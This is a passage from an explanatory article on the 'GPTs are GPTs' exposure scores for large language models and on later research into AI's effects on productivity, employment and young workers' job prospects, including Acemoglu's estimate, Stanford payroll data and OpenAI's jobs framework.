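The first two figures had barely changed. The summary does not name the scores, but its wording matches alpha for the first figure and zeta for the second. The nearest equivalents in the 2023 paper, based on human labels, are 2.3% and 47.3% of occupations. The 19% is a beta figure, and it has also changed little. *Study*, a heise online news report on the *Science* version, gives 18.5% of workers, along with the same 80% as before, and says this version covers 923 occupations, fewer than the earlier one.

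The new presentation is better because it shows how much of the estimate depends on software that may not exist yet, and readers don't have to accept the half credit in beta. The higher figure is about 25 times the lower one, which also shows how little "GPTs are GPTs" estimated LLMs could do alone.

### Are LLMs a general-purpose technology?

"GPTs are GPTs" uses its scores to argue that LLMs are a general-purpose technology, meaning one that improves over time, spreads throughout the economy and prompts complementary inventions.

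The paper relies on earlier research for the first criterion instead of testing it, and Rock told Benzell and Fradkin that the authors thought it obvious. Later evidence supports the criterion. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Exposure Scores* that the best models' score on an index of AI capabilities has risen by about 26% since GPT-4.

For the second criterion, "GPTs are GPTs" cites its estimate that 80% of workers have at least some exposed tasks. This supports the idea that LLMs could be useful almost everywhere, but it does not show that they are already widely used. The paper mentions early signs of adoption, such as ChatGPT's rapid growth, without studying adoption systematically.

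The evidence on the third criterion is the gap between alpha and zeta. Extra software adds 32 percentage points to the share of exposed tasks by human labels and 42 by GPT-4's, more than twice the share exposed to LLMs alone. But the instructions told annotators to use E2 when it was "easy to imagine" software that would help, so the gap measures how much useful software they could imagine rather than how much existed. "GPTs are GPTs" gives real examples, including GitHub Copilot for programmers and Casetext for legal research, but a few products cannot establish the size of the effect.

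"GPTs are GPTs" makes a good case that LLMs had the potential to become a general-purpose technology. Its title states that they already were one, which the 2023 evidence could not show.

If "GPTs are GPTs" is right that LLMs are a general-purpose technology, precise forecasts of their effects are less credible. The effects of such technologies have been hard to predict in their early years, partly because people must reorganise their work to benefit. Co-author Daniel Rock gave the example of electricity. Factories first replaced the central steam engine with one large electric motor, then gave each machine its own motor over the following decades. He expects the effects of LLMs to take a few decades as well.

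### What exposure does not predict

"GPTs are GPTs" defines exposure as a proxy for potential economic impact, without distinguishing between helping workers and replacing them. It also states that LLMs' ability to do a task does not guarantee that firms will adopt them or that workers will become more productive, because those outcomes also depend on costs, regulation, trust and habits. For example, a lawyer who must check every answer against the original documents may save little time.

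Some press coverage missed these distinctions. Vice reported the 2023 paper as a bet by OpenAI that most workers would have at least part of their jobs automated. Tech Brew wrote that AI "could perform" more than half the tasks in 1.8% of jobs, although the paper estimates only that people could do those tasks in half the time. But Tech Brew also reported the authors' view that nobody may be able to tell in advance whether LLMs will augment or automate a job.

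Rock has been blunter than the paper, telling Benzell and Fradkin that "exposure is not automation" and that the scores are not designed to predict wages or employment. He rejects the slogan "If you're exposed, you're hosed", saying he has seen no data to support it. The team also scored whether an LLM could do a task with no person involved. Rock says this score flags only a very small share of tasks, and he is not fond of it either.

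Even a large time saving does not necessarily reduce employment. If translation becomes cheaper, customers may order so much more of it that translators stay busy, or they may order the same amount from fewer people. Rock made this point to Knowledge at Wharton, contrasting customer service with financial analysis. The exposure scores contain no information about demand, so they cannot be used to tell which outcome is more likely for a given job.

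The labels also describe the technology of 2023. The annotators had to imagine a model that could take in about 2,000 words and knew nothing about the past year. Searching the web for recent facts or summarising a longer document therefore counted as E2, though an ordinary chatbot can now do both. Rock thinks reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, probably call for new labels, but he is not keen to produce them himself. Putting the old questions to newer models may not be enough to update the labels. Lund and colleagues describe an attempt with three later models, in which the highest average exposure was 3.6 times the lowest.

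## What later data show about exposed jobs

Since 2023, economists have used the exposure scores to forecast growth and to look for signs that AI is changing employment. Most find no large overall loss of jobs. Several find that young people are having more trouble getting into exposed occupations, but economists still disagree about how much of this is due to AI.

### From exposed tasks to productivity

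Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, made the best-known forecast built on the scores. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), he reasons that if AI works by making particular tasks cheaper, total factor productivity (the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital) rises by roughly the share of tasks affected multiplied by the average cost saving on them.

He began with an estimate from the 2023 scores that about 20% of US tasks are exposed. Many of those would cost more to automate than they would save, so he counted only the 23% that firms could profitably automate within ten years. That leaves 4.6% of all tasks. Early experiments suggested that LLMs saved an average of 27% of labour costs, or about 14.4% of total costs. The gain over ten years is therefore:

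0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 = 0.0066, or 0.66%

Acemoglu lowered this to about 0.53%, or roughly 0.05% a year, because the early experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn and he expected smaller savings on harder ones. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* gives his estimate of total GDP growth over the decade from AI as 1.1% to 1.6%, which is higher because it includes the effect of extra investment.

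Each input is open to question. The 23% comes from research on computer vision, which may be a poor guide to the cost of automating office work with an LLM. The 20% depends on how one turns task labels into a share of the economy. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) uses the same framework and scores, but counts a job as exposed if AI could automate at least half of its activities. It estimates that 40% of labour income is exposed, almost twice Acemoglu's figure. With his other numbers unchanged, this would double the gain to about 1.3%.

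*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects more broadly that he claims to cover AI's whole effect on the economy but leaves out the most important channels. His formula omits new tasks that AI might create, and its inputs describe the models of 2023. Better models could raise all three inputs at once, and because the formula multiplies them, doubling each would make the gain eight times as big, at about 5%. Acemoglu's result is a reasonable estimate of what early LLMs would do if they never improved, but they have improved a great deal.

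### Young workers in the payroll data

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), from Stanford, is the study that has drawn most attention to young workers. It uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American firms. The main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers each month. The researchers divide occupations into five groups by exposure, using GPT-4's beta scores from *GPTs are GPTs*, and compare employment in each group by age.

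Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

Earlier versions of the study gave declines of 13% and then 16% as their main result, but those figures came from a statistical model that adjusted for changes at each firm. The gap grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026 by the simpler measure the authors now prefer.

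The gap comes from firms hiring fewer young workers into exposed jobs. The rate at which young workers leave or lose these jobs has fallen at least as much as in the least exposed jobs. Base pay has hardly diverged between more and less exposed jobs, though the data leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs.

The 2023 scores give each occupation a single score regardless of who does the job, so they do not predict a difference between age groups. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI can more easily replace knowledge found in textbooks and written procedures than knowledge gained through experience. Jason Furman, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama, gives an example in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (2026). He thinks AI could do 95% of his earlier work there as a junior staff member, which was mostly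 analysis and writing. He does not think it could replace him as chair, because that job was largely meetings, briefings and testimony.

### Does AI explain the gap?

Interest rates are one rival explanation, because they began rising in March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. Another is that the spread of remote work hurts young people in exposed jobs, which can often be done from home. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested these explanations at firms with records going back to 2018, comparing the most and least exposed fifths of occupations while holding other characteristics constant.

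| What the comparison holds constant | Change in employment of 22-to-25-year-olds, most exposed fifth relative to least exposed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 percentage points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Working from home | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 (not statistically significant) |

Accounting for sensitivity to interest rates barely changes the result. This test is limited because the measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may miss effects on office work. Leaving out technology firms or computer occupations also changes little, which suggests that the result doesn't just reflect a slump in the technology industry.

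Education is a more serious problem. Accounting for it halves the gap, and no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates, so it is hard to separate the effect of AI from that of a bad job market for graduates. The authors reply that education may be part of how AI affects jobs, since colleges teach the kind of knowledge AI reproduces well. They also find that exposed occupations fell behind even among jobs that few graduates do. This is good evidence against the claim that education explains the whole gap, but it does not show how much of the gap is due to AI.

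The exposed occupations had also boomed during the pandemic. Their employment of young workers, relative to the least exposed occupations, rose to about 13 percentage points above its 2018–2019 level by mid-2020 and has since fallen by about 30 points. By November 2022 it was back near its 2018–2019 level, so the end of the boom cannot by itself explain the further fall of about 17 points. However, *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) argues that these jobs began to deteriorate before the technology arrived, and some of the later fall could be a continuation of that trend.

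It is also unclear how far the result applies outside ADP's clients, which tend to be large firms. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13.2 percentage points in the ADP data but only 2.2 in the national American Community Survey, and the margin of error for the smaller figure includes zero. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the Stanford authors' summary of their update, traces the discrepancy mainly to education, health care and public administration. The Stanford authors rightly present their findings as descriptive, not as an estimate of what AI caused.

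### Studies that find little overall effect

The Budget Lab at Yale examined whether the mix of occupations had changed since ChatGPT's release. If AI were automating jobs at scale, the share of workers in the jobs most at risk should have fallen. Its researchers report broad stability over the first 33 months in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*. Another Yale analysis, from October 2026, also found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

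Headlines overstate the conflict between Yale's results and the Stanford data. Across all ages, the firms in the ADP sample employed about 6% more people in June 2026 than when ChatGPT came out, and employment grew by about 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so a steep fall in their employment barely affects the total.

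Robert Fairlie and Jane Wu of UCLA studied recent college graduates, a group that many people expect AI to hurt. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (2026), they found that unemployment among these graduates did not spike in the summer of 2026, nor did it rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who want a job but do not count as unemployed made the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but this broader rate also showed no significant increase.

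The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reaches a similar conclusion from the opposite pattern. Unemployment has risen over three years for both young graduates and young non-graduates, which the institute takes as a sign that AI is probably not the cause.

Both studies treat people without degrees as a group that AI should affect less. On average it should, but bank tellers, office clerks and receptionists have fairly exposed jobs, and the Stanford study found a gap in jobs that need no degree. If AI is making it harder for both groups to find work, comparing them will hide part of the effect. Unemployment figures also don't capture a graduate who gives up on programming and takes a job in a less exposed occupation, whereas the payroll data would show one fewer programmer.

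Peter McCrory, head of economics at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, reached a similar view to Yale's in July 2026. He wrote in an essay that "we don't see significant impact of AI on the U.S. labor market" (described in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*). Workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people use Claude to automate had fared no worse in unemployment than others, and he did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. McCrory's evidence shows that such losses had not begun on a large scale by mid-2026, but they could still occur later in that period.

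### What people actually use AI for

The 2023 scores estimate what people could do with an LLM. AI companies can compare these estimates with what people actually ask their models to do. Anthropic matches conversations with Claude to tasks in O\*NET and sorts them by whether Claude does the task for the user or helps the user do it. In a March 2026 study, Maxim Massenkoff and McCrory used such data to build a new measure of exposure. According to a summary by the marketing firm Digital Applied (2026), the study found much less exposure than theory predicts, and almost none for about 30% of workers, including cooks and mechanics.

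The Stanford researchers used Anthropic's classification to test whether the type of use matters, and it appears to. Among 22-to-25-year-olds, employment fell by about 10 percentage points more for each standard deviation increase in automation, which is a typical difference between occupations. Augmentation, or use that helps workers, had no clear effect on the young but was associated with slightly higher employment among those over 40. This is the best evidence so far that displacement and augmentation have different effects, though it is still a correlation.

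The classification is difficult. Alex Martin Richmond, a labour economist at OpenAI, gave an example at the company's event *Understanding the Labor Market Through Real-World Usage Data* (2026). She can hand an analysis to Codex, now OpenAI's coding agent, but must then check the result, a task that did not exist before. A log of the conversation might include only the part that AI automated.

OpenAI made its own comparison of possible and actual use in *The AI jobs transition framework* (Richmond, 2026). Richmond used the 2023 scores to measure what was possible and matched work-related ChatGPT conversations from late 2025 to O\*NET tasks. She counted a task as fully realised if it came up as often as expected from its share of working time, and as half realised if it came up half as often. In every broad group of occupations, use fell well short of what was possible according to the scores.

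Her figures cover only consumer accounts, so they leave out some use at work, and they do not identify users' occupations. In a separate sample of work messages, OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* found that 21.8% concerned tasks from the user's own occupation and 16.8% concerned tasks from another. The remaining 61.5% were generic, such as writing emails. Heavy use for a lawyer's tasks may therefore partly reflect people using ChatGPT instead of a lawyer, which could affect lawyers' jobs quite differently from lawyers using it themselves.

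### OpenAI's jobs framework

Richmond mainly wanted to replace rankings by exposure with a framework closer to what employers might do. It covers 921 occupations and about 148 million US jobs. According to OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026), the framework uses three questions: whether AI can do a meaningful share of the tasks, whether a person is still central to the work, and whether lower costs would increase demand enough to absorb the gain in productivity.

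The last question turns on elasticity, or how strongly demand responds to price. If AI makes legal advice 10% cheaper and people buy 15% more of it, lawyers may have more work than before. If they buy only 2% more, the same work needs fewer lawyers. The answers sort jobs into four groups:

| Expected outcome | Share of jobs | Examples | Possible exposure | Realised exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
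| Higher automation risk | 18% | Data-entry clerks, telemarketers | 90.0% | 23.8% |
| Reorganisation | 24% | Lawyers, accountants, teachers | 67.1% | 14.9% |
| Growth with AI | 12% | Tutors, financial advisers | 72.4% | 22.7% |
| Less immediate change | 46% | Electricians, roofers | 27.4% | 6.4% |

OpenAI does not treat exposure, or even the 18% figure, as a forecast of job losses, because a job can survive when AI can do most of its tasks. The law may require a person, as when a court reporter must certify a transcript, or customers may prefer one. Employers also need time to reorganise work and may find automation costs more than it saves.

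The framework considers more relevant factors than exposure alone, but its results are not much more reliable. Richmond had GPT-5.4 models judge both the need for a person and the elasticity of demand, and she says the elasticities are approximations that can't replace causal evidence. Some classifications are puzzling. Her report places software developers among the occupations with the most elastic demand, which should mean growth, but OpenAI's summary lists them as likely to reorganise.

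Richmond also presents the usage data as support for her categories. Use is highest in the jobs at most risk but almost as high in the jobs she expects to grow, so it is little help in predicting which of the two outcomes to expect.

### The co-authors' later work

Daniel Rock, who appeared at the same OpenAI event in April 2026, did not think that rapid adoption contradicted weak effects in the statistics. Under the "productivity J-curve", an idea he developed with Brynjolfsson and Chad Syverson, firms first spend money and effort on new processes that statisticians struggle to measure, so productivity can appear to stall or fall before it rises. This is plausible, but it means that today's weak results are not evidence for or against large effects later. Rock co-founded Workhelix, which advises companies on adopting AI, so he has a commercial interest in firms making such investments.

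Sam Manning later studied what would happen to workers if they lost their jobs, in work that Lund and colleagues place among the studies that build on the 2023 scores. In January 2026 he and Tomás Aguirre estimated that 26.5 million of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter have above-average means of coping with a job loss, such as savings and transferable skills. About 6.1 million, many of them in clerical jobs, are both highly exposed and poorly placed to adapt, so a government could not use exposure alone to identify which workers need help.

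### Why the unemployment studies disagree

Age explains much of the difference between the Stanford and Yale results, but some studies disagree even about the same outcome. Barış Kaymak, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, reports in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (2026) that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among the young. Workers were taking longer to find new jobs rather than losing jobs faster, which agrees with Stanford's evidence on hiring. McCrory found no such difference in unemployment, and Richmond found the reverse. In her data, unemployment rose by 0.6 percentage points in the jobs with less immediate change and by 0.3 points in each of the other groups.

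Different dates may explain part of this. Richmond's comparison starts in early 2024, so it misses any rise in 2023 that Kaymak's includes. The measures also differ. Kaymak ranks occupations by what AI can do, McCrory by what people use Claude to automate, and Richmond by a mix of exposure, human necessity and demand.

The choice of measure can change which workers count as exposed. In the second-lowest fifth of workers by wage, 33.7% are in mostly exposed occupations on the 2023 scores, but 23.9% are on the updated index by Mouchel and colleagues. Lund and colleagues also describe 2025 research by Frank and others that found that no single exposure score predicted the risk of unemployment well, but a combination of five predicted it much better. The Stanford result depends less on the choice of measure. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated their analysis with five other measures, employment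 of 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth still fell, by 10% to 13%.
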